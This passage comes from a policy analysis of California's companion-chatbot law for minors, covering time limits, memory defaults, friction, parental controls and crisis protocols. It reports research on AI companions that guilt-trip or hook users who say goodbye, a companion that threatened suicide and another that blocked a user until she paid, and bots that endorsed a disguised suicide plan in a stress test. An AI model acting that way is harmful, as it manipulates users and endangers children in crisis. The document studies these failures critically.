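From November 2019, China limited under-18s to 90 minutes of online games a day, or three hours on public holidays. Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*, analysed more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion accounts. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week. Heavy play did not fall after the restriction. An account was 1.14 times as likely to play heavily in any given week, an increase the researchers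 had decided in advance would be too small to count as meaningful.

The data didn't include players' ages, which considerably weakens the finding. If minors held a tenth of the heavy accounts and all of them obeyed, heavy play would fall by only a tenth, and a rise among adults could easily hide that drop.

In 2021 China cut the allowance to one hour in the evening on Fridays, weekends and holidays. An industry body, the China Game Industry Group Committee, reported the following year that more than 75% of young gamers played for less than three hours a week. Zendle and colleagues checked the 2021 rules and again found no overall drop in heavy play. Both findings could be correct if minors cut back and adults didn't, or if many children had switched to adults' accounts, where the industry's figures wouldn't count them as young.

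China's gaming limits are the closest precedent for California's caps. Evasion should be easier in California, because China ties gaming accounts to a national identity system, while Adam's Law starts with an age that someone entered on a phone. But Californian parents can raise the limits, so fewer children will have a reason to evade them.

From November 2011, South Korea barred under-16s from online computer games between midnight and 6 a.m., largely to protect their sleep. One often-quoted estimate is that they slept about a minute and a half longer a night. *Effect of the Online Game Shutdown Policy on Internet Use, Internet Addiction, and Sleeping Hours in Korean Adolescents* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2018) used national surveys and found no lasting effect of practical importance. Children could log in with a parent's identity number, and the ban excluded most mobile games just as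 players were moving to their phones. The government announced in August 2021 that it would abolish the ban.

The Korean case suggests that legal quiet hours may do little if they cover only one kind of product and children still have a phone in the bedroom. But some chatbots may be harder to replace than games. A child who wants help with an essay can easily switch to another company's assistant, but a child attached to a particular character can't take it along, and a substitute won't have quite the same manner or history with the child. Limits on companion chatbots could therefore have more effect than limits on games did, but also cause more distress.

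### Cutting off a user in distress

Nobody has measured what happens when a time limit ends a conversation with someone in crisis. Fang and colleagues count distress at being separated from the chatbot as part of emotional dependence, so being cut off is likely to be hardest on the users the limit is meant to help.

A compulsory pause doesn't always calm people down. In *Breaks in Play*, Blaszczynski, Cowley and colleagues (2016) had 141 students play computer blackjack and interrupted some of them for three or eight minutes. The eight-minute break left players with stronger cravings to continue. Students playing blackjack are very different from a lonely teenager using a chatbot at midnight, but the result is a reason to test session limits before assuming they are harmless.

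Adam's Law makes no exception to its time limits for a child in distress. If a girl tells a chatbot in her 118th minute of the day that she doesn't want to be alive, then by the law's wording the chat should end two minutes later. It would be indefensible to show her only a message telling her to come back tomorrow. The operator's crisis protocol still applies, and the cap covers only time spent chatting with companion chatbots. A screen that connects her to a helpline is not a companion chatbot, so the operator can keep it open after the chat ends.

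Some operators may prefer to let the chatbot keep talking to a suicidal child past the time limit until the danger has passed. This could help if the chatbot reliably steers her towards other people. It could be disastrous if the chatbot behaves as ChatGPT did in the account of Adam Raine's family, who say the long conversations were themselves the danger. Children might also learn that talking about suicide gets them more time. Connecting the child to a trained person avoids both problems, if one is available.

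Most children who reach a limit will be upset about something much less serious, or just annoyed. But a limit without warning can still cut a child off while they are telling the chatbot about being bullied. A notice ten minutes earlier takes the operator almost no effort and gives the child time to finish.

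## Default settings, friction and parental controls

Adam's Law sets a default time limit, which has no effect until a child has used up the time. It also turns off persistent memory and push notifications by default, and these two settings apply from the first message.

Most people keep a product's default settings. *Citizens Versus the Internet* points out that understanding and changing these settings can take time, effort and even guidance. A protection that is off by default therefore mostly helps families who already know about it.

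People also abandon protections they can switch off. *Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* describes an app that interrupts people who scroll for too long. Of its 472 daily users, 53% no longer got interruptions because they had turned them off or set the threshold too high to reach. These people had installed the app to control their own behaviour. A teenager who never asked for a protection would probably drop it even sooner, which is the main argument for letting only a parent change it.

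### Memory and notifications

Turning memory off is meant to stop a chatbot from seeming to know the child better every week. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, an interview and diary study of 16 young adults who had dated AI companions, one woman said her companion would suddenly mention a small detail from days earlier, which made her feel he had really remembered. Another grew fonder of her companion as the app kept records and adapted to her.

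The default also has drawbacks. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's head of global policy, argues in *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety* that memory lets teenagers continue long learning projects without starting over, and helps ChatGPT recognise "concerning patterns". OpenAI has a commercial interest in memory, but she is right about schoolwork. Without memory, a 14-year-old revising algebra has to explain every evening what she got wrong the night before. The law reduces this repetition slightly by not counting preferences, including educational settings, as memory. The chatbot could probably remember that the student likes step-by-step help, but not which problems she failed.

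The safety argument for conversational memory is weaker, because an operator can look for patterns in a user's messages without letting the chatbot use those patterns in conversation. Adam Raine's family says OpenAI's systems flagged his messages for months. A system like that could keep running with conversational memory off.

The text on GovBuddy relaxes the memory rule for users aged 16 and 17. They can reopen and continue a stored conversation, as long as the operator doesn't use such conversations to build a lasting profile of them. The operator may also turn memory on by default if it has effective guardrails. These guardrails could stop the chatbot from recalling or extending earlier talk on topics the operator considers risky, or they could be research-backed technical controls, such as limits on long exchanges.

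This exception could leave a lot of memory in place. A 16-year-old could return every night to the same months-long chat with a character, and the model could use as much of the chat as it can still process. The law is unclear for younger children because it doesn't define where one conversation ends and the next begins. The guardrails also depend on which topics the operator lists. If the operator lists self-harm but not loneliness, the chatbot can keep building on what a lonely teenager has told it.

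Turning off notifications is meant to stop the chatbot from drawing a child back into conversation. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* reports that one woman's AI companion messaged her while she was visiting her boyfriend, asking where she was and why she was "with a person and not me right now". If a child has already put the phone away, as break prompts encourage, a message like that can lead them to pick it up again.

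A child loses much less under this default than under the one on memory, probably little more than the occasional study reminder. But the law names only push notifications, so an operator might still send the character's messages by email or text. The law also requires reasonable measures against urging users to return frequently, which may limit such messages.

### A pause before the chat

Friction is a small, deliberate obstacle before an action. An operator could add a few seconds' wait before a companion chatbot opens, or ask users to confirm that they want to start a session after midnight or switch on a romantic persona. Friction at the start of a session comes before the character has written anything, whereas a break prompt arrives in the middle of a conversation, when leaving is hard.

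The best-studied example is one sec, an app that people install to interrupt their own use of other apps, mostly social media. When they open an app they have chosen to limit, one sec shows an animation, for six seconds by default, then lets them continue or back out. *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse* (Haliburton, Grüning et al., 2024) analysed data from 1,039 users over an average of 13.4 weeks. Over time, people tried to open the limited apps less often but continued in a larger share of their attempts. The researchers interpret this as more intentional use, though some people may have got used to the animation. Use of the limited apps seemed to rise when people took breaks from one sec and fall again when they returned, so the friction may not create a habit that lasts without it.

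The website of the app one sec advertises a 57% reduction in app use. This figure comes from a six-week study of 280 people and measures how often they opened apps, not how long they used them. Participants backed out of 36% of their attempts to open an app, and by the end they were making 37% fewer attempts than in the first week. In a separate online experiment with 500 people, the option to back out had the strongest effect. The delay also helped, but a message encouraging people to reflect did not. For a chatbot, a "Not now" button may therefore work better than a warning that asks users to reflect.

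These results are somewhat less convincing because David Grüning, who co-wrote both papers, is one sec's lead scientist, and because people who install such an app already want to cut down.

The most relevant evidence on teenagers is a six-week field experiment with 269 Danes aged 13 to 17, reported in the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025). *Disrupting Digital Habits Among Danish Adolescence* describes the experiment as randomised. Small pauses made participants aware of their screen time. Their social media use dropped significantly, particularly during school hours, and they had more time for sleep. They didn't feel that the apps had become worse or that they were missing out. If a pause before a late-night chat had the same effect, it would address lost sleep, which a daily cap can fail to prevent.

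Other studies are less encouraging. In *Active nudging towards digital well-being*, which used the iPhone's built-in settings, people's old habits began to return after a few days. *Effects of an intervention targeting social media app use on well-being outcomes* reports a randomised trial with 70 participants, half of whom received full-screen nudges to use social media less. Changes in well-being did not differ significantly between the two groups, although such a small trial could easily miss a modest benefit. Lockouts work better than notifications but often frustrate users, according to a review cited in *Before You Scroll Again* (2026).

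Researchers have tested friction in chatbots much less. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) had 24 people do short writing tasks with an ordinary chatbot and with six versions that added an obstacle to every exchange. One version required prompts of at least 20 words. Another blurred the reply unless the user held down four keys at once. All six made the work slower and more demanding, and made people feel that the writing was more their own. The researchers had dropped long delays at the design stage because such delays might feel punitive.

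Their aim was to keep writers thinking, not to help anyone leave the chatbot, so we can learn little about dependence from the results. But the version that made people draft their own answer before they saw the chatbot's could suit a companion. A teenager who asks what to say to a friend after an argument could draft a message before seeing the chatbot's suggestion. The version that replied only with questions would probably be a bad idea, because the companions in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* ended nearly every exchange with a question, and this kept users talking.

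That study also shows the limits of asking users to confirm a romantic persona. One woman's relationship began after an AI wrote an essay for her and added thanks to "my human partner". She hadn't switched anything on. Confirmation works only if the model avoids romance until the user asks for it, which requires a restriction on the model's output. The confirmation screen could then tell an adult what the character will remember, what it costs and how to end the relationship.

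### Letting users leave

People often say goodbye to a chatbot before they close it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations across three datasets, and more often in longer conversations. A farewell is a clear signal to the operator that the user wants to stop.

The researchers then tested how six popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. A language model played the user and exchanged four pairs of messages with each chatbot before saying goodbye, 200 times per app. Five of the apps used guilt, hooks or other pressure in an average of 37.4% of their replies to the goodbye. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.AI and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did this.

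Flourish's result shows that operators can avoid such replies. The test doesn't show that the other five companies intended them, because a model trained on romantic fiction might plead with a user without anyone planning it. Operators can still test for these replies and train the model not to produce them.

De Freitas and colleagues tested how well the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. Each participant got one of six replies at random and could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

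| Reply to the farewell | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A plain goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A complaint that the user hadn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| The character grabs the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| "But before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

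Curiosity explained much of the effect of the last reply, and anger led people to answer the others. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. In a sample of participants who answered one of the five manipulative replies, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% were polite, as they might be to a person.

The delay was less than a minute and a half, and the participants had only just started using the chatbot and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. Guilt had no measurable effect on these participants, but it might well affect someone after ten months of nightly conversations. Even a short delay matters if it happens at every bedtime or restarts the conversation.

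The "one more thing" hook was the most effective and the one people minded least. Only 4% of those who wrote back after it reacted negatively, compared with 33% of those who wrote back after the character described grabbing their arm. An operator that relies on complaints would therefore remove the clingy characters and keep the more effective hook. Adam's Law has a similar weakness. It requires reasonable measures against discouraging breaks, which clearly covers "Please don't leave", but a company could argue that "one more thing" doesn't discourage users from taking a break.

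China's duty to stop promptly when a user asks to leave deals with this better, because it also rules out prolonging the conversation. Such requests can be hard to recognise. "I'm going offline now" is clear, but "I should sleep" may be only a remark. A sensible design would have the character say a short goodbye and then send nothing until the user writes again. A user's goodbye can also signal suicidal intent, so the crisis protocol should check for this before the chat closes.

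Ending a relationship with an AI companion can be harder than ending a single chat. When one woman in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* tried to leave a possessive character, it threatened to kill itself, and she was afraid to try another AI relationship. Another woman's companion would argue with her and block her. She used up her free messages trying to win it back, and then had to pay for more. The researchers, Chen and Hiniker, recommend designing companions to accept the end of a relationship gracefully.

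Their participants included people who had posted publicly about their relationships, so these participants' experiences may be unusually intense. Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026), in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, found milder experiences among 22 adults who chatted for a month with a companion that the researchers had built and that had no paid subscription. Its persistent follow-up questions made some people feel pushed, but users kept control over when each chat ended.

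Reminders can also make it easier to leave a chat. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*, ChatGPT's break reminders for teenagers now stress that nobody has to answer the chatbot straight away. This could help the many people who keep replying out of politeness.

### Friction for the user or for the operator

Operators also use friction that makes it harder for users to do what they have already decided to do. De Freitas and colleagues mention apps that let people delete an account only from a desktop browser, and opt-out buttons with labels such as "No, I like paying full price".

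Friction is better judged by whether users would choose it in advance, knowing its purpose, than by a rule that allows it when they start a chat and bans it when they leave. An adult who sets a daily limit may want a delay before they can raise it, but few people would choose to have a character plead with them at midnight to stay.

| Moment | Serves the user | Serves the operator |
|---|---|---|
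| Opening a companion late at night | A short pause with a "Not now" button | A message from the character inviting the user back |
| Starting a romance | The user has to confirm | The character flirts unprompted |
| Saying goodbye | The chat ends | The character has "one more thing" to say |
| Raising a self-set limit | The change starts the next day | One tap removes the limit |
| Deleting an account | One confirmation and an offer to download the chats | The character begs, or deletion requires another device |

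### What parents can control

ChatGPT's parental controls work through linked accounts. Neowin's *OpenAI launches parental controls for ChatGPT to protect teens* reports that parents can set quiet hours and turn off voice, memory and image generation. They can also keep their child's chats out of model training. BetaNews' *OpenAI introduces parental controls for ChatGPT* adds that parents can lift the extra content filters but teenagers can't. In August 2026, OpenAI added Study Hours, which either the parent or the teenager can set. During these hours, ChatGPT by default guides the student through a problem with questions.

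The default memory setting matters because it applies to every family that never changes it. In OpenAI's original parental controls, memory stayed on unless a parent turned it off. From July 1, 2027, Adam's Law requires memory to stay off for Californians under 16 unless a parent turns it on.

Other companies have given parents different powers. In March 2025 Character.AI introduced a weekly email that told parents how long their child used the service and which characters the child talked to, but not the content of the chats. Parents received it only if their teenager invited them. Meta announced in October 2025 that parents would be able to turn off their teenagers' private chats with AI characters, block particular characters and see the general topics discussed. In January 2026 it said it would suspend teenagers' access to these characters until a new version was ready. Chinese law requires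 that parents be able to receive safety alerts, see summaries of use, block characters and restrict spending, according to Latham & Watkins.

Few families have used similar parental controls on social media. Snap's chief executive, Evan Spiegel, told senators in January 2024 that about 200,000 parents used Snapchat's Family Center, when the app had roughly 20 million teenage users in the United States. The Washington Post reported that month that fewer than 10% of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022. Parents may take chatbots more seriously after the publicity about Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, and Adam's Law requires operators to promote their controls through reminders, updates and tutorials. Even so, controls that parents have to find and switch on will probably not protect most children.

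Teenagers can also get round the controls. They can unlink their ChatGPT account from a parent's, although OpenAI then tells the parent. When Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, tested the controls in autumn 2025, he got past them in about five minutes by logging out and creating a new account. This is now less useful because OpenAI's age prediction may move the new account to the teen version, but the parent's settings don't carry over. California's age signal should help similarly on the child's own phone, though not on a friend's laptop.

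### Children without an engaged or safe parent

Adam's Law keeps its defaults in place when no parent links an account, so it protects a neglected child better than a system in which parents have to switch protections on. But it also prevents a responsible 15-year-old from using memory for schoolwork if their parents won't spend ten minutes linking an account.

Parental controls can also harm a child whose parent is abusive or hostile. The law lets parents disable access completely for a child under 16, so an abusive father could cut off a child who had asked a chatbot whether the father's behaviour was normal. If parents could see the topics of a teenager's chats, as in Meta's plan, a parent who is hostile to gay people might learn that their child had asked about being gay. An operator can reduce this risk by showing parents how long a child chats and which settings apply, but not what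 the child discusses. However, this also limits what a caring parent can see.

Emancipated minors, who are legally independent of their parents, seem to have no way to change the default settings until they turn 18, even if they live alone and support themselves. The law treats everyone under 18 as a child and lets only a parent change the defaults, but it doesn't count the parent of an emancipated minor as a parent for this purpose.

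### Testing the controls with families

Adam's Law requires operators to test their safety features every two years. The first test is due by January 1, 2028, so it may come six months after the defaults take effect. Operators must use representative samples of children and parents, and document their design decisions.

An operator could ask parents to link an account, find the memory setting and explain what it does, then count how many succeed without help. It could also randomly assign families to different designs. *How does the design of social media content controls shape users' choice?* (Shakhina, Skotida and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment on this question in Britain.

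The law sets no pass mark, so an operator that found only a third of parents could locate the memory setting, and recorded this, would arguably still have met the duty to test. But it would struggle to claim that parents can "reasonably locate" the controls, which the law requires separately. The word "representative" may matter most, because parents who volunteer for a usability study are probably more engaged than average. An operator therefore also needs to recruit parents who have never opened the settings, including some who don't read English well.

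## Detecting a user in crisis and getting help to them

A crisis protocol matters in very few conversations, but a mistake in one of them can lead to someone's death. The operator has to notice that a user may be in danger, judge how certain that is, and choose a response, from showing a phone number on the screen to calling the police.

Most of the twelve state laws that Tobey and colleagues compared prohibit offering a chatbot in the state without a crisis protocol. Several also require the protocol to cover other dangers, such as eating disorders or violence to others. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require escalation procedures, meaning a stronger response for users who show repeated or severe signs of crisis.

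| Step | The operator's main choices | What the laws require |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Check single messages or whole histories; add human review or not | Detection in all twelve states |
| Show resources | A banner, a line in the chatbot's reply, or both | Referral in all twelve states |
| Connect to a helpline | A number to copy, a link, or a direct connection | Oregon: a link to the 988 crisis line. Adam's Law: direct access for a child in imminent danger, unless the operator alerts a parent |
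| Alert someone the user knows | A parent, or a contact the user has chosen | Adam's Law: a parent, unless the operator gives direct helpline access. China: a guardian or emergency contact |
| Involve emergency services | Never, or only after a person has reviewed the case | Adam's Law doesn't require it |
| Keep records | What to keep and for how long | Adam's Law: at least three years in some cases |

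An operator can satisfy the basic referral duty with one line of text. Oregon's law also covers users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after getting the referral. Mayer Brown explains that operators must use clinical best practices to decide how the chatbot intervenes further in those cases. By both sides' accounts, Adam Raine kept talking to the chatbot after receiving many referrals.

### How many users show signs of crisis

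The best-known estimates come from OpenAI's own data. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the shares of users and messages that showed each of three kinds of warning sign in a given week. The last column shows how many users those shares represent, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users that STAT's *Voice-first chatbots will exacerbate AI’s mental health threat* (2026) attributes to ChatGPT.

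| Warning sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Users a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. The 0.15% for suicide covers only explicit signs, so the share of users with any sign of suicidal thinking is probably higher. The share of messages includes both explicit and implicit signs.

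OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement can change these numbers a lot. If its system wrongly flagged one user in a thousand and OpenAI didn't correct for this, false alarms would make up about two-thirds of a 0.15% estimate. STAT was still citing the October figures in April 2026, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have published newer ones. No comparable estimate seems to exist for companion apps, where the rates could be very different.

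### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are at risk. A detector catches 90% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would correctly flag 1,350 people and miss 150. It would also wrongly flag 9,985 people, so only about 12% of its 11,335 alerts would be correct.

Users at risk are so rare that even a detector that catches most of them and wrongly flags only a small share of healthy users will raise more false alarms than correct ones. OpenAI compares this to medical tests for rare diseases.

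| Detector | True alerts | False alerts | People missed | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 1,350 | 9,985 | 150 | 12% |
| A stricter threshold: catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 600 | 47% |
| A better detector: catches 90%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 1,350 | 999 | 150 | 57% |

An operator can make its alerts more reliable by raising the threshold, but in this example that means missing 450 more people. The right threshold depends on what happens after an alert.

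The first detector is accurate enough to trigger a banner. Nearly 10,000 people see a helpline number they don't need, but most can ignore it, and some may find it useful. Anthropic's published protocol for Claude deliberately shows the banner to people who want to help a friend in distress and to people discussing fiction about suicide. People do learn to ignore messages they see too often, but that harm is small compared with the harm of missing someone in crisis.

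If the same alerts went straight to the police, officers would visit more than seven people who weren't at risk for every one who was. Even the true alerts would rarely identify someone about to die. Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, said that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years (quoted in Saltz and Leibowicz, *AI and Suicide Prevention*, 2026).

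Having people review flagged messages can help. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* describes a detector for messages that patients sent to a large American telehealth provider. It caught 98% of potential crises, and 66% of its flags were correct. Crisis specialists typically read the flagged messages within 8 to 13 minutes of their arrival. Before the system existed, this typically took nine hours. These patients were probably much more likely to be in crisis than the average chatbot user, which makes it easier to flag messages accurately.

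Human review is also hard to scale. With 800 million users, the first detector in the table would flag about nine million people. A small team could not read that many conversations in a week, so an operator that wants a person to check every alert needs a much stricter detector for alerts than for banners.

### What detectors miss

Detectors work best on explicit statements, which teenagers often don't make. In their research review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues (2026) find that chatbots do much worse when signs of risk are indirect, ambiguous or spread over many messages. In one study they cite, chatbots responded inappropriately at least 20% of the time to prompts that only implied suicidal intent, such as a mention of losing a job followed by a request for dangerous information.

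*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* describes a test in which researchers posed as a depressed girl who wanted to join her AI friends "in eternity". Three of the ten therapy and companion bots, including both companion bots, did not detect her meaning and supported the plan. All ten had reacted immediately to explicit suggestions of suicide or violence. This was a small pilot study, but a filter that looks for explicit words would fail in the same way.

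Companion apps also did much worse than general assistants in a larger test. For *Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns*, Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues (2025) had one researcher play a teenager in three crises: suicidal thoughts, sexual assault and drug or alcohol use. The researcher tried each crisis with 15 companion chatbots and 10 general assistants, and two paediatricians rated the transcripts without knowing which chatbot each came from.

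| | Companion chatbots | General assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised that the teenager needed more help | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the teenager to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |
| Gave an appropriate response overall | 22% | 83% |

The researchers finished their analysis in July 2025, before most of the state laws existed, so companion apps may have improved since. The results also cover three kinds of crisis, but the basic legal duty concerns suicide and self-harm. Still, these were among the most visited chatbots, and a referral is the easiest part of a protocol to get right.

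Chatbots can find it harder to respond well to a user at risk in a long conversation than in a single message. In tests that Anthropic published in December 2025, its then newest models responded appropriately to about 99% of single messages with a clear risk. In conversations with several exchanges, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios and Sonnet 4.5 in 78%. The longer tests also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Anthropic has since released newer models, which may do better.

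OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on. In October 2025 it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. This estimate is encouraging, but OpenAI wrote the test and decided what counted as a good answer. When it asked clinicians to judge responses to sensitive conversations, they agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

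An operator can rely less on the model by running a separate detector over the user's whole history. Such a detector could detect when flagged messages become more frequent, and it could still take an early statement of suicidal intent into account after the user says a later question is only hypothetical. Zuromski and colleagues describe a study in which many models stopped taking the first statement into account within two turns. A detector of this kind requires the operator to store a record of distress across conversations, which many users would find intrusive.

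Adam Raine's family says OpenAI's systems flagged his messages for months. If that is right, the failure came after detection, and better detection would not have been enough.

### From a phone number to a person

There is very little evidence on whether people contact the helplines that chatbots recommend. Zuromski and colleagues found no research on whether young people do. They cite interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None of these adults reported using a crisis line despite the chatbot's referrals, and some found the referral distressing. People who had called and felt better might have been less likely to take part in the interviews, but the result is still a reason not to assume that people who are shown a helpline number get help.

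The most useful experiment comes from the Dutch suicide prevention helpline. About 3,800 people a month take an anonymous test for suicidal thoughts on its website. About 70% score in the severe range, yet fewer than 10% of those continue to the page on contacting the helpline.

Van der Burgt, Mérelle and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Down Barriers to a Suicide Prevention Helpline*, recruited 1,222 people with severe suicidal thoughts who said they weren't very likely to contact the helpline. The researchers asked all of them to choose a reason, then randomly gave some a message that addressed that reason, with quotations from counsellors and someone who had sought help, and gave the others a general text. At the end, everyone saw a button to exit and another to reach the helpline.

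Of the 772 people who finished, 33.1% of those given the tailored message pressed the helpline button, compared with 35.7% of those given the general text. Tailoring the message made no measurable difference to how many people pressed the button, but it slightly increased how likely people said they were to make contact later.

Many people in both groups pressed the button, considering how reluctant they had been. The share was about 22% even if everyone who dropped out is counted as a refusal. Asking people why they hesitate and then offering a direct choice may help more than persuasive wording. The trial can't establish this, because both groups got the question and the buttons, and people who join a study may be more willing to act. The researchers also couldn't tell whether people who clicked went on to talk to someone, because the helpline is anonymous.

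People's most common reason for not contacting a helpline, which 27% chose, was that their problems weren't serious enough. A chatbot could tell them in one sentence that helplines are also for people who aren't sure they need one.

Operators can also make help easier to reach. *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots* found that only three of seven chatbots gave a specific number to contact in a crisis scenario, and two of those gave it late and without a link. Zuromski and colleagues report that some platforms now let users contact a hotline from within the chat. Claude's banner also offers a digital safety plan, according to Anthropic. Someone who won't call a stranger might still be willing to write a safety plan, which in clinical practice lists the person's warning signs, ways of coping, people to contact and steps to keep dangerous items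 out of reach.

The most ambitious version is a warm handoff, in which one helper stays with the person until the next takes over. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which warm handoffs worked significantly better than electronic referrals for adolescents with depression and anxiety, but that research took place in a clinic with human staff. A chatbot could ask permission, open a chat with a counsellor and pass on a short summary the user has approved, so that the user doesn't have to start again. Zuromski and colleagues, who work for the helpline Crisis Text Line, call for research on this and note that someone must decide what happens when no counsellor is free.

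Ending the conversation can leave a user in crisis with nobody to talk to. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a survey of people who had turned to a chatbot in a mental health crisis, 32% said they had no professional or peer available at the time. Until the user reaches a person, it is probably better for the chatbot to keep talking calmly and point them towards help than to refuse and give a phone number.

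Talking to a counsellor may ease a user's distress, but it doesn't ensure that they get further care. In one study of American crisis lines, suicidal callers were less distressed by the end of the call, though the study had no control group. In another study, only 35% of callers who got a new referral to mental health care had made or kept an appointment two to four weeks later.

### Alerting a parent or a chosen contact

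In both of the deaths that shaped these laws, the parents found out about the conversations too late. Alerting parents is the most direct way to address this. Unlike a chatbot, a parent can sit with a child, remove dangerous items from the house and call a doctor.

Adam's Law applies when an operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm by a child. According to the text on GovBuddy, the operator must then do at least one of two things: notify the parent, if the accounts are linked and the alert doesn't risk serious harm to the child, or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. An operator could therefore comply by offering the crisis line every time, without ever notifying a parent.

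A June draft was much broader. According to the California Assembly's privacy committee, it would have required alerts within 12 hours by default whenever a linked child's account showed a substantial risk of any harm the bill covered. Those harms included financial and emotional harm, so parents would probably have received many false alarms. The final version reduces false alarms but no longer guarantees an alert.

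According to Latham & Watkins, China's rules require operators to collect the details of a guardian or emergency contact at registration, and to alert that person promptly if they detect a life-threatening situation. If a user is in an extreme emotional state, the chatbot must also generate calming content and encourage them to seek help.

The main objection to alerts is that people may stop confiding in the chatbot if they think it will tell someone. Zuromski and colleagues list fear of parental notification among the reasons suicidal young people avoid help. Varadarajan (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 adults who had recently had mental health problems and had turned to AI for emotional support, and concluded that such support needs to address the downsides people see in telling others. A user who fears an alert could switch to an app without one, leaving the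 original operator unable to detect a crisis, though nobody has measured how often this happens.

The person who gets the alert may be contributing to the crisis. In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, 40% of respondents had turned to a chatbot because of a distressing situation with another person, and conflict often made them reluctant to ask people for help. Alerting a violent father could endanger his child. The exception in Adam's Law accounts for this risk, but an operator will usually know about the violence only if the child has mentioned it.

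OpenAI's alerts for adults address several of these objections. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature in which a user nominates one adult, who has to accept. If the system detects a serious concern, ChatGPT first tells the user that it may notify this person and suggests ways for the user to start the conversation. Trained staff then review the case, with a goal of under an hour. If they agree that the concern is serious, the contact gets a short message that says self-harm came up in a worrying way but includes none of the chat.

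This only works if people set it up before a crisis, and those with nobody to nominate can't use it. An hour's wait for the review can also be too long, so the helpline should appear at once.

An operator could use most of this design for teenagers. It could explain the alerts when the accounts are linked, which Adam's Law already requires, and again before sending one. It could ask the teenager whether it is safe to tell the parent, and use the helpline if the teenager says no or the history suggests abuse. It could also let the teenager choose another adult in advance, such as an aunt. The law wouldn't count a message to her as notifying a parent, but the operator could still comply by also offering direct access to the helpline.

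### Calling emergency services

Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that was referring self-harm cases to the police in early 2026. They quote OpenAI's August 2025 policy, which allowed referrals for threats to other people but not for self-harm, out of respect for users' privacy.

There are good reasons for this caution beyond false alarms. A police visit can end in violence, especially for minority groups, or in an involuntary hospital stay. Some people avoid helplines because they fear being hospitalized against their will. An operator also may not know where the user is.

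The case for calling emergency services is strong when someone says they have already hurt themselves and gives an address. A policy of never calling would protect that user's privacy but could let them die. It is usually better to connect the user to a crisis line, where a trained person can ask questions and call an ambulance if necessary. An operator that makes these calls itself should have a person confirm each one, and should call only when the danger is immediate and the user can't or won't contact help.

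### Keeping records

Records let investigators and families find out what happened, which Sewell Setzer's mother says she still can't fully do. Adam's Law requires an operator to keep the relevant conversations in a usable form for at least three years if it has notified a parent of an imminent threat, or if it knows that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with the chatbot. The operator can't delete the child's account during that time.

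Notifying a parent triggers the duty, so an operator that instead gives the child direct access to a helpline doesn't seem to have to keep anything unless it later learns of a death or serious self-harm. A company worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to prefer the helpline, regardless of which option is better for the child.

A second gap affects children in abusive homes. Once an operator knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the chats, it must notify a parent "if practicable", unless it has already done so. This part of the law doesn't repeat the exception for alerts that could endanger the child. An operator could argue that telling a violent parent isn't practicable, but the legislature would do better to add the exception.

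## Testing whether a protection works

An app can have a crisis protocol that doesn't work. Korabench's *We Evaluated the AI Apps Kids Use Most* tested 11 apps by using them as a child would, and found a crisis hotline that had been out of service since 2023. Checking only that the app displayed a number would have missed this.

To judge a measure, a designer or regulator needs to find out whether it is present and working, whether users notice and understand it, whether their behaviour changes, and whether harm decreases. A measure can succeed at one of these and fail at the next. For example, a break prompt may appear on time, and users may read and understand it but keep chatting.

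### Is it present and working?

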